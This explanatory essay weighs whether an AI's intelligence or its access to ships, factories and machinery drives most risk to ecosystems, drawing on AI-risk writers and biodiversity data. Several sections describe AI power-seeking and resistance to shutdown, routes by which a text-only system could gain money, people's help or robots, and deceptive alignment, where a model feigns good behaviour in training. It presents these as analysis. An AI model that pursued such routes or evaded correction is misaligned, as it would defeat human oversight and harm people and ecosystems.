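# Whether intelligence or access to physical means is the main driver of AI risk to ecosystems

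## What the question means and how ecosystems are damaged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could damage ecosystems on a large scale because they plan well, because they control the ships, factories, laboratories and machines that change the physical world, or both. Writers on AI risk disagree about which matters more. The answer affects whether a government or company should first limit how capable the systems become or what equipment and money they can use. An ecosystem is a community of organisms and its physical surroundings, and the biosphere is all the ecosystems on Earth.

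One way to illustrate the disagreement is to ask which of two imaginary AI systems would be more dangerous to the sea. The first plans better than any team of human experts but can only send text. The second runs a fleet of several hundred fishing vessels, but it plans badly, following a few crude rules about where to steer and when to lower the nets.

Someone who picks the fleet can point out that only nets remove fish. Someone who picks the planner can reply that the fleet will never have more ships than its owners give it, whereas a message may reach a minister who sets catch limits, a bank that finances trawlers, or an engineer who has the password to the fleet's control software. A more cautious person might refuse to choose before learning who reads the planner's messages and whether the fleet's owners can switch it off. The disagreement is partly factual, since nobody knows quite how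 easily a good plan can be turned into ships, but much of it comes from how the question is worded.

### Intelligence, physical means, goals and effective power

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from a looser set of abilities (planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering) and adds two properties that a dangerous system would need. The first is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on a model of the world. The second is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and surroundings. In this report, intelligence means the ability to model the world,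 plan and choose actions that achieve a goal across many settings, so a program that only plays chess, however well, has little intelligence in this sense. Strategic reasoning means the planning part of that ability.

Physical means are whatever is used to turn a decision into a physical change, including robots, vehicles, factories, laboratories, energy, materials, and people who carry out instructions. A system has direct access when it operates the equipment itself, as the fleet controller does. It has indirect access when it pays, persuades, instructs or deceives the people or software that operate the equipment. The text-only planner has no direct access and an unknown amount of indirect access.

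A careless definition of either term can decide the argument. If everyone the planner might persuade counts as part of its access, it has more access than the fleet. If everything it obtains by persuasion counts as a product of its intelligence, access plays no part in the explanation. A fair division counts skill at persuasion as intelligence and the opportunity to use that skill (a bank account, an audience, a staff that acts on its advice) as access.

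A third factor is a system's goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals orthogonal, meaning that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. The planner might be working to restore cod stocks, in which case its intelligence would help the cod. Effective power is the change a system can actually bring about. It depends on the system's abilities, its access and the barriers around it, such as inspectors, locks, laws, rivals and lack of fuel, so neither intelligence nor access alone is an adequate measure of it.

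Harms also differ in whether their source resists being stopped. Carlsmith contrasts a malfunction, such as a nuclear meltdown, with the loss of control over a power-seeking agent. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. The fleet controller, left running by mistake, is closer to the contamination. It takes fish until someone stops it or the fish run out, while a capable planner with a bad goal might take steps to keep anyone from stopping it.

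### Instrumental convergence

Most arguments that a capable AI system would damage ecosystems rest on instrumental convergence and don't assume hostility to nature. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give a capable agent reason to seek resources and continued operation. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and says they would be present in sufficiently advanced systems "unless explicitly counteracted". Its example is a robot built to win at chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that the robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent unplugging. It would play better with more computing power and more money, so it also has a reason to acquire both, and a goal of only winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid theft. Bostrom argues more generally that many intelligent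 agents are likely to pursue anything that would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

This claim holds only under certain conditions. The agent must have goals that more resources would serve, it must recognise this, and nothing else it values can outweigh the gain. Acquiring the resources must also be worth the effort. Bostrom allows that it may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power.

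In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks known cases of training gone wrong, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests, fall far short of supporting the last claim.

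This is an objection to the arguments for convergence, and it leaves open what future systems will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to supply a better argument. He models an agent that moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events ending in a set of possible outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's final goals, he randomly draws its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, with no outcome favoured in advance. Roughly, a convergent instrumental goal is one that an agent with such random goals would more likely than not pursue. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is such a goal. He also proves that in many situations no convergent goal ranks all of the agent's options, so the thesis yields no prediction there. It predicts most for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute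 power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, ran a similar test with randomly selected desires and found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. By Tarsney's account, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

Motive depends partly on opportunity, both in Tarsney's result and in Bostrom's caveat about cost, so changing a system's access can change what it has reason to do as well as what it can do. Thorstad's objection, which asks for proof that agents would go to extremes, loses some of its force for ecosystems because they can be badly damaged without extreme behaviour. Fishing companies, for example, have emptied fishing grounds in pursuit of an ordinary profit. A weak form of the thesis, on which systems seek somewhat more fuel, land or fish than anyone meant them to, would be enough for a great deal of ecological harm.

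### How people already damage ecosystems

The best-known ranking of causes comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for its member governments. It announced the ranking in *Nature's Dangerous Decline 'Unprecedented'* (2019), a media release whose text the Ecosystem Services Partnership also carried. In descending order of global impact so far, the five direct drivers are:

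1. changes in land and sea use, such as clearing forest for fields;
2. direct exploitation of organisms, which includes fishing, hunting and logging;
3. climate change;
4. pollution;
5. invasive alien species, meaning organisms that people carry outside their native range and that spread there.

The European Commission's summary of the assessment ranks land-use change as the main cause of damage since 1970 on land and in fresh water, but direct exploitation, mainly fishing, as the main cause in the sea. The imaginary fleet is therefore an example of the leading cause of marine damage. A later statistical synthesis, *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022), also ranked land-use change first and direct exploitation second overall. It moved pollution up to third and found climate change and invasive species significantly less important than the top two. These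 rankings cover only the damage done so far, and climate change is making the other drivers worse.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) reports that humanity has breached seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are limits that researchers proposed in 2009 to define a safe operating space for civilisation. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026), four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, the flows of nutrients, and novel entities such as synthetic chemicals. Researchers measure biosphere integrity by the rate at which species die out and the share of natural plant growth that people take. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps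 irreversible change but does not mean immediate catastrophe.

People caused all of this damage with ordinary intelligence and an enormous quantity of machinery, without AI playing any large part. This gives some initial support to the view that physical means are the main driver. Four of the five drivers also grow roughly with the amount of physical activity behind them: hectares cleared, boats at sea, fuel burned, chemicals released. Invasive species are the exception, because a few individuals can establish themselves, reproduce, and cause damage far out of proportion to the equipment that delivered them.

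The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) summarises the assessment as tracing the five direct drivers to indirect drivers that rest on societal values and behaviour. Spending is one example. The World Wildlife Fund's latest *Living Planet Report*, as summarised in Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), estimates that about $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature in 2023, against $220 billion for activities that protect or restore it. A system that can only send text would have to act through indirect drivers, by influencing budgets, prices, laws and opinions. If it could redirect even a small part of such a sum, it would not need its own ships to damage ecosystems, but the two sides dispute whether it could.

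### Four scales of harm

"Damage to ecosystems" can mean harm at any of four scales. Local damage affects a bay, a reef or a valley, while the same species survive elsewhere and can return. In a regional collapse, an ecosystem as large as a sea basin or a rainforest loses the species or conditions that sustained it and does not recover by itself for decades or longer. Parts of the Amazon could collapse this way, since scientists warn of a tipping point there, according to NDTV. A mass extinction removes a large share of all species worldwide, often defined as three quarters, within a geologically short time. The end of complex life would leave microbes but no animals, plants or fungi.

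Each larger scale of damage requires much more than the last. A single ship can wreck a reef. A regional collapse takes a sustained effort by many machines, or one invasive species introduced in a vulnerable place. To cause a mass extinction, a system would have to alter land, climate or ocean chemistry across continents and keep doing so. To end complex life, it would have to make everywhere, including the deep sea, uninhabitable for all plants and animals. Proof that an AI system could cause local damage is therefore very weak evidence that it could end complex life.

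Headline numbers are easy to misplace on this scale. The Living Planet Index follows 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species, which declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) puts the decline for marine species at 59%. Both figures are averages across populations, not counts of animals lost. Scripps News notes that about half of the populations are stable or growing. Steep declines among the rest pull the average down. Extinction is permanent, but some steep declines have reversed. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna were collapsing after decades of overfishing, and neither is now classed as overfished.

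Harm to people is a poor guide to harm to ecosystems. If a disease killed most people but infected no other species, farming, fishing and fuel burning would shrink. Many wild populations would probably recover, although abandoned industrial plants could poison some places for a long time. If automated industry instead grew tenfold and kept everyone fed and healthy, people might see it as prosperity, but it could still take the forests, rivers and seabeds that other species live in.

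Arguments about human extinction apply only partly to ecosystems. Torres (2022), in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, argues that superintelligence is an environmental risk because the arguments that it would cause human extinction also imply that it would destroy the biosphere. This is true of the argument that a misaligned system would consume the biosphere for its matter and energy, but not of scenarios in which a system removes people and leaves other life alone.

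### Three readings of "main driver"

Even people who agree on all the facts can give different answers to the question, because "main driver" has at least three meanings.

The "main driver" may mean the factor without which the harm would not occur. By this definition, physical means always qualify, because something has to cut, burn or poison a forest to destroy it. Great intelligence often does not qualify, since a crude controller can overfish. But some harms might require a system that can plan around inspectors and rivals. Both factors are necessary for those harms, so this definition cannot identify which is the main one.

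Or it may mean the factor that explains why harm occurs in some cases and not in others. The answer then depends on which cases one compares. If a hundred fleets are the same size but their controllers differ in skill, skill will account for most of the difference in how many fish they catch. Among a hundred equally skilled planners, only ten of whom have ships, access to ships will account for nearly all of the difference. The first comparison resembles a world in which companies connect every AI system to the same tools, and the second resembles one in which a few operators give AI systems control of machinery while most do not. Whether each factor can be assigned a percentage of the blame is a technical question about causation.

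A regulator who asks about the main driver is likely to mean the factor on which action would do the most good, which need not be the largest cause. Green sea turtles recovered, according to Scripps News, because people protected nesting beaches, cut artificial light along coasts and persuaded fishing fleets to adopt gear that lets turtles escape. The fleets kept fishing, but changing their gear was worthwhile because it cost little relative to what it saved. A safeguard on an AI system can be worthwhile for the same reason, regardless of how much the system's intelligence or its physical means contributed to the danger.

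The three readings may each give a different answer about the same system. Someone could consistently hold that physical means are necessary for every ecological catastrophe, that differences in intelligence will determine which AI systems cause one, and that the best place to intervene is the law on who may own a fishing fleet.

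## The view that intelligence is the main driver

People who think a text-only planner is a greater danger to the sea than a fishing fleet probably assume that ships are easy to obtain. Engineers and investors act on plans, so a system that plans well could get shipyards and ships built. On this view, a system's intelligence determines how much equipment it can eventually control, however little it controls today.

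### What human minds did with very little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expressed this view in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He imagines an observer judging early humans by their physical equipment. Other animals had claws, shells or venom, while humans had soft fingers too weak to break a tree. Humans had no metal, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt any. The observer would have laughed at the idea that they would one day set off nuclear explosions or alter DNA. Yudkowsky then asks why anyone still believes that an AI system can do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer builds it a robot body.

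He also objects to treating the products of thought as if people had just found them. Somebody had to invent guns, yet people say that intelligence is no match for a gun. Humans also invented money and keep it working by believing in it, but people still ask where an AI system would get any. Charisma, which people often contrast with intelligence, also comes from the brain.

The essay makes a good case that thought, with very little else, can produce great physical power. But early humans had hands, stone and wood, and they still needed many generations to develop steel, during which their brains changed far less than their tools. A system that can only send text would first have to get people to act for it, though it would start in a world already full of machinery, money and people who read messages.

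Carlsmith begins with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous open pit in Utah. No other species makes anything like them, and the reason seems to be something about human minds. He then examines a popular argument that people have the power to decide whether chimpanzees survive mainly because of human intelligence, not strength. According to this argument, if chimpanzees could have chosen whether to build humans, they should have been careful, and so humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves.

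Carlsmith calls the argument from human control over other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Human control over other species is also limited, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. A single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so much of the power attributed to human brains may come from the tools, trade and know-how that societies have accumulated. Carlsmith gives most weight to the fact that people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

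The doubt about culture bears most directly on whether intelligence or physical means is the main driver. If human dominance comes from accumulated culture, a more intelligent newcomer does not automatically acquire that culture. An AI system trained on human writing would acquire the large part that is written down, but not the physical workshops.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives reasons to think that machines could become far more intelligent than people. In Carlsmith's summary, neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while modern computers run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals cross an optical link about a million times faster than they move along a nerve. Computers can also fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull, and their owners can copy and edit the programs on them.

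These comparisons are between components, and nobody can calculate from them how much better such a system would plan. Torres works out that a system thinking a million times faster than a person would get through roughly two years of thought in a minute. By the same arithmetic, it could think for some 38,000 years while a freighter spent two weeks crossing an ocean. It would no doubt plan the voyage very well, but its speed of thought would not make the ship sail faster.

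### How a planner would obtain physical means

The general argument behind these examples has four steps:

1. An agent without physical means can buy them, build them, borrow them or get someone else to operate them.
2. Choosing one of these possibilities and carrying it through takes planning, learning and persuasion, so a more intelligent agent does it better.
3. The possibilities are so numerous that people cannot close them all off, and a good enough planner will find one that is still open.
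4. The physical means that such a system ends up with are therefore a result of its intelligence. Lack of access delays it but is not an independent limit.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published the fullest statement of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page in the book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, describes how an AI running on a computer could affect the physical world. The routes fall into four broad kinds.

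Money is the most general means, because it can be used to buy the others. A system that can use the internet directly can do whatever a remote worker could do from a computer, including earn money.

A system can also work through people by paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They also cite GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew partly because it flattered users too much, after which many users demanded it back. Their other example is the hundreds of people who turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of something a language model had produced. These examples are weak evidence that a system could get people to help with anything as demanding as taking over industry. The people at the parade only gave up an evening for what they thought was free entertainment. A crime boss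 in prison can rely on associates who already fear him or owe him money, while a new AI system would first have to acquire such associates.

A highly capable AI system could also act through existing robots. According to the supplement, poor software limits today's robots more than poor hardware does, so such a system could get more out of them. It might take them over by hacking or by deceiving their operators, or a company might put it in charge of them. If highly capable AI takes a long time to arrive, there will be more robots for it to use.

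The last kind of route is new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at every kind of thinking that matters, would not need robots. A couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory might be enough. This route matters most to their case, because a system that takes over existing firms and machines is limited at first to what they can do. It also has the least evidence, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

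Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument only for a system that can interact with users or the wider internet. Without any output, even a perfect planner would change nothing. They therefore claim that a small amount of access is enough, and that beyond it more intelligence can substitute for more equipment. The first two steps of the argument are hard to deny. The third is weaker, because whether people can close off the remaining routes depends on how closely they watch and how much time they have. If a plan takes thirty years to build up a fleet, people have that long to notice it. The argument therefore depends on evidence about speed, which the example of early humans cannot supply.

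### Why nature might not recover

Torres applies the argument to other species. A superintelligence could destroy forests without being hostile to them, just as people who burned fossil fuels changed the climate without intending to. If its operators told it to cure cancer, it might convert the whole planet into research laboratories, and if they told it to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, it might convert the planet into a computer. Either would leave little room for other life. Torres therefore classes the risk as environmental and calls for a protest movement modelled on Extinction Rebellion. However, Torres says little about how a system running on a computer would take over the planet. Torres says that it would think a million times faster than people and could quickly gain control of the economy, laboratory equipment and military technologies, but this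 assumes the third step without arguing for it.

Software needs land because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, no digital realm exists apart from the physical infrastructure that runs it. People have no instinctive interest in rock a hundred metres underground, but they dig giant pits in it because they want metal. They do not eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a lot of it to feed cattle. Similarly, a system that cared only about computation would have a use for matter and energy, to build more processors and cool the ones it had.

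*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* (2024), by a writer who goes by the name plex, argues that nature would not recover if humanity were wiped out by a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want. Some people take comfort in the thought that nature would recover from human extinction. This may well be right after a nuclear war or extreme warming, given enough time, because the surviving species would have the sunlight, land and water to themselves. An AI system that had wiped out humanity would still be there, using the same sunlight, land and matter as other living things and using them more capably. Humans have already captured much of the biosphere because other species could not keep up with them, and plex argues that a superintelligence would outcompete everything alive in the same way.

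Damaged ecosystems that recover usually do so because whatever was damaging them stopped. Under plex's assumptions it never stops, which is the best reason for ecologists to take the intelligence view seriously. But plex also assumes a system that can run mines, power plants and factories without people. That requires enormous physical means, so intelligence is the main driver only if it produced those means.

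In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares adds that living things are a source of energy. He recalls, from a figure he says he has not checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, a system could burn the biosphere only once for ten days' worth of sunlight, but could collect sunlight every day by covering the land with solar collectors. Ecosystems are therefore in more danger from being in the way than from being fuel. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe machines that turn the Earth's surface into infrastructure and give off enough waste heat to boil the oceans, which they say they mean literally. This would end complex life, the largest of the four scales of harm, and would require industry far larger than humanity's.

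One commenter on plex's post doubted that a system could use most of the planet. An Earth-like planet consists mainly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and the scarcer elements that machines need might run out long before a system had taken the planet apart. This would save the Earth's interior, but the factories and solar collectors would still occupy the surface, where ecosystems are. Another commenter suggested a more important exception, that a system might kill people because they could switch it off but see no such threat in plants and animals.

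In the discussion under the post, plex put the chance that AI kills off humanity but nature survives at less than 0.1%, and asked Owen Cotton-Barratt for his odds. Cotton-Barratt, who had called the destruction of nature a plausible consequence but not a clear one, guessed about 1%. He put nature's chances much higher, at tens of percentage points, if AI wiped out most people but not everyone. None of these numbers comes from a model. Cotton-Barratt's two guesses differ so much because, in most of the futures where he expects nature to survive, the AI also keeps a few humans alive, so he is really guessing about the AI's goals.

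### Whether "sufficiently intelligent" assumes the conclusion

The third step is that a good enough planner will find an open route. If "good enough" means good enough to find one, the step is true by definition and gives no evidence about whether a real system would find one.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel thinks these men are clever, but not in the way people mean when they talk about superintelligence. A president achieves so much because millions of people follow the instructions of his office. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Belief in intelligence* had made a similar point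 years earlier, asking how he would distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, since those words also describe an agent's ability to achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "intelligence" for a system's ability to predict and steer the world, whatever process inside the system produces it. They don't insist on a precise definition, and say that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not he understands the chemistry. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a vague concept can't describe a real danger, but it is less help in working out which factor drives the danger. The answer matters for choosing a response, just as a firefighter needs to know a little chemistry to decide whether to remove the fuel or smother the flames.

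A better defence is to define intelligence more narrowly. Carlsmith limits it to a list of abilities, such as planning and learning, and expressly sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives". The claim that intelligence brings access then becomes a factual claim that could be false. But Carlsmith includes power in his description of the systems that worry him. They have what he calls advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. These tasks grant power in today's world because laboratories, factories and armies already exist and act on the results.

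The view can be tested by specifying a system's abilities before asking what access it could gain. Suppose a system does better than any human on tests of science, strategy and persuasion, and starts with an ordinary internet connection and no money. Whether it could gain control of a fishing fleet within a year is an open question, and failure would count against the view. If the abilities are not specified, supporters of the view can simply assume a system intelligent enough to gain any access it needs. Supporters of the opposing view could likewise assume a fleet large enough to empty the sea however badly its controller planned, which nobody would take as proof that intelligence is unimportant.

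### Whether caring slightly would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on the goals of superintelligent machines as well as their intelligence. According to the supplement's outline, they argue in the third chapter of their book that such machines would pursue ends, in the fourth that no human would have chosen those ends, and in the fifth that the machines would achieve them better by taking resources that people need to survive. Only the sixth chapter concerns the machines' ability to build their own infrastructure and make the world uninhabitable. Because three of these four chapters are about goals, an opponent can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the power of intelligence and still reject their conclusion.

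Despite his post's broader title, Soares asks only what a system completely indifferent to living things would do to them. Asteroids and the Sun hold far more matter and energy than the biosphere, but such a system could take them all. It might also enclose the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth even if the system never touched the planet. He offers horses as a precedent. Their numbers fell dramatically when cars replaced them, and the rest remain because some people like horses.

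Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that it should have been quantitative. He guessed that a system would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, and that keeping the Earth liveable for people might slow its expansion by about a month. Even a slight preference for sparing people would therefore be enough for the system to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies already spend a much larger share than that on things like protecting the environment.

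Sparing the biosphere would take a similarly small share of a system's resources, at least in the long run. The Earth intercepts slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave the planet in daylight by giving up about that fraction of its energy. Soares's point about indifference still holds, because even half a billionth is worth taking if the system has no reason to leave it. The disagreement is over whether the system would have such a reason.

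Soares thinks that making an AI system care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it entirely the right goals. Christiano responded to this view in a comment on a later post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He pointed out that humans, the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, care a little about creatures too weak to threaten or repay them. He did not think anyone could be confident that AI systems, which learn by imitating humans, would care less. By his account, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and machine-learning systems roughly none, because human kindness depended on so many accidents of evolution and history. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, and a single example is a poor basis for confidence either way.

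Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that an AI system that cared slightly would probably care in the wrong way. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement, they observe that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. Given the technology, many people would alter the screwworm fly so that its larvae no longer ate living animals. An AI system with some drive towards conservation might similarly "improve" humans, for instance by removing loneliness or music. The supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives the example of a system that counts all life forms nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals.

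Christiano finds this unconvincing in the case of people. Someone who wants to help a creature and learns that it hates the proposed help will normally try something else. But this safeguard depends on being able to ask, which is impossible with a wetland. Someone can also be kind to animals without wanting their species to continue. One commenter in the discussion loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without chickens.

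However, the argument about editing was made for humans, and it is much weaker for ecosystems. A person without loneliness or music might hardly count as the same person, but a biosphere with a gentler screwworm fly would still contain nearly all of its species. Even extensive changes of this kind would be a much smaller loss than boiled oceans, and a world remade to suit nematodes would presumably still need soil. A system could get many details wrong and still keep most species alive, so slight care probably has a better chance of saving the biosphere than of giving people a future they would choose.

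This hope is weaker while a system is still confined to the Earth. Christiano's fractions are shares of everything that a system could eventually reach in space. On the Earth alone, forests, rivers and seabeds make up a large part of what is available, and sparing them would mean giving up much more than a billionth. Christiano thinks that rapid industrialisation wrecking the climate is a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere. His estimate of a month's delay is also for keeping people alive, and people can live in places where coral reefs and rainforests cannot.

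In the scenario *AI 2040*, a robot economy moves most activity into space to protect the Earth's environment. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* (2026), a critical commentary, says that 99% of that world is under conservation, compared with about 18% in nature reserves today. It calls this a bit optimistic, because much economic activity has to happen where people are. Like Soares and Yudkowsky's scenario, *AI 2040* combines highly capable AI with vast industry, but the outcome for ecosystems is the opposite because the goals are different.

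Goals may matter less if several powerful systems are competing. Christiano thinks competition is the most likely reason an AI takeover would end in human extinction, because a system that expands a few days faster than its rivals can end up with a much larger share of everything. Even a system that cared about rainforests might clear them to avoid losing. Soares doesn't expect a long struggle because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that system would have no rivals and would give up very little by sparing the forests.

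## The view that access to physical means is the main driver

People who hold this view can still think that planning matters. In fishing, for example, they can think that good plans are easier to come by than ships, so the number of ships determines how many fish survive. The view takes two forms. In one, the physical world and human institutions limit even a brilliant planner, so extra intelligence adds little power. In the other, people give AI systems control of ships, factories and farmland because it is profitable, so the systems don't have to scheme to get it. RAND, an American research organisation, has made a similar argument about human extinction, finding that an AI system would need control of key physical systems to cause it.

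### Limits outside the system

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They write that power, or "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for AI's impact, and they think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Power in this sense is nearly the same as effective power. They think people are powerful because of their technology.

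The Industrial Revolution gives this view some support, because human power grew far too quickly for better brains to explain it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, asks how people developed technology in the first place, if not through intelligence, much as Yudkowsky did about guns. The two points are compatible, because inventing tools took intelligence, but the difference between a Stone Age hunter and the captain of a trawler is almost entirely in the tools they have.

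*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between a new AI ability and its effects on society. Developers improve a model and then have to turn it into a product. Users have to learn what the product is good for, and after that organisations and laws may have to change. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

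Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from farming. OpenAI's engineers work with the tractor manufacturer John Deere, and directly with farmers, on a system that recommends how to apply pesticide. The recommendation affects insects and streams only after a farmer has accepted it and driven a sprayer across the field. A much better model would still depend on farmers to do the spraying. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For this reason, they don't expect an AI system to become a superintelligence even if it repeatedly improves itself.

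Their essay also gives evidence that adoption is slow. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own software and probably misses the heaviest users. Its more important objection is that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave, and is weak evidence about the technology itself or what institutions will have done with it in fifty years.

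A technology can be normal, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and still do great damage to ecosystems. Chainsaws and diesel engines took decades to spread and institutions adapted to them gradually, yet people used them to clear forests and empty fishing grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise, since they expect AI to have profound effects. A review of their essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, observes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms AI is doing now, which it says include environmental impacts. Their case is strongest against the risk of a sudden catastrophe that leaves people no time to respond, and much weaker against the risk of damage from thirty years of steady expansion.

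### Experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a related argument in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how a cell ages by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but researchers have to check them against processes in real cells and atoms, which happen at their natural speed. In a later version, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly says that intelligence is needed but not sufficient,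 and that data, experience, imagination and perseverance are needed too.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, doubts that people have made good use of the data they had. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and it took people most of that time to build a microscope. A better thinker might therefore need fewer experiments, perhaps ten instead of a thousand. It could also run them faster, run many at once, or waste less effort on each.

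The reply's main historical example is the Second World War, when, by its own rough guess, research went three or four times faster than before. But two of the four causes it gives are more military spending and more trained scientists, and it expects an AI system to copy this success by first gathering a large amount of physical and social capital. This concedes a good deal to Kelly, because if faster research requires laboratories and money, a system that has neither must get them first.

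Both sides are arguing about discovery, however, and most damage to ecosystems requires none. People already know how to overfish, for example. Kelly's examples, such as curing cancer and preventing death, are things that nobody yet knows how to do. His argument is a reason to doubt that an AI system could soon invent a wholly new way of destroying the biosphere, but not a reason to doubt that a system with a fleet of ordinary trawlers could overfish.

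### Forecasts decay

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) think that planning far ahead gains little, even for a system that does it very well, because the world is chaotic.

A planner with vastly better information than its rivals might forecast a chaotic system only somewhat further ahead, because small errors in the starting measurements keep multiplying. Suppose the error starts at e and doubles every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts d × log₂(E/e) days. If d is two, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and cutting it to about a thousandth extends the forecast by only twenty.

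Some outcomes are easy to predict, even though next year's storms are not. For example, a fishery will decline if boats catch fish faster than the fish breed. A planner can also revise its plan every week, so it doesn't have to forecast ten years at once. Where unpredictability does matter, it mostly limits the text-only planner, which has to guess how ministers and banks will respond to its messages, while the fleet only has to find fish this week.

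A reader commenting under *AI will change the world but won't take it over* described a danger, usually called deceptive alignment, that depends less on long forecasts. Suppose a system acquires an arbitrary long-term goal during training. The system could best achieve many such goals by still having them after training, so it has a reason to perform well in training and avoid having them changed. It needs to understand only that training can alter its goals. What it could do afterwards would still depend on what its owners let it control.

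### Who keeps the limits in place

An outside limit on an AI system is often just a person who can refuse. Persuasion can't change the cost of ships or the years it takes to build them. But a fishing company's AI adviser needs only a manager's approval of the route to move the existing fleet, and the manager may be tired, easily persuaded or keen to cut staff costs.

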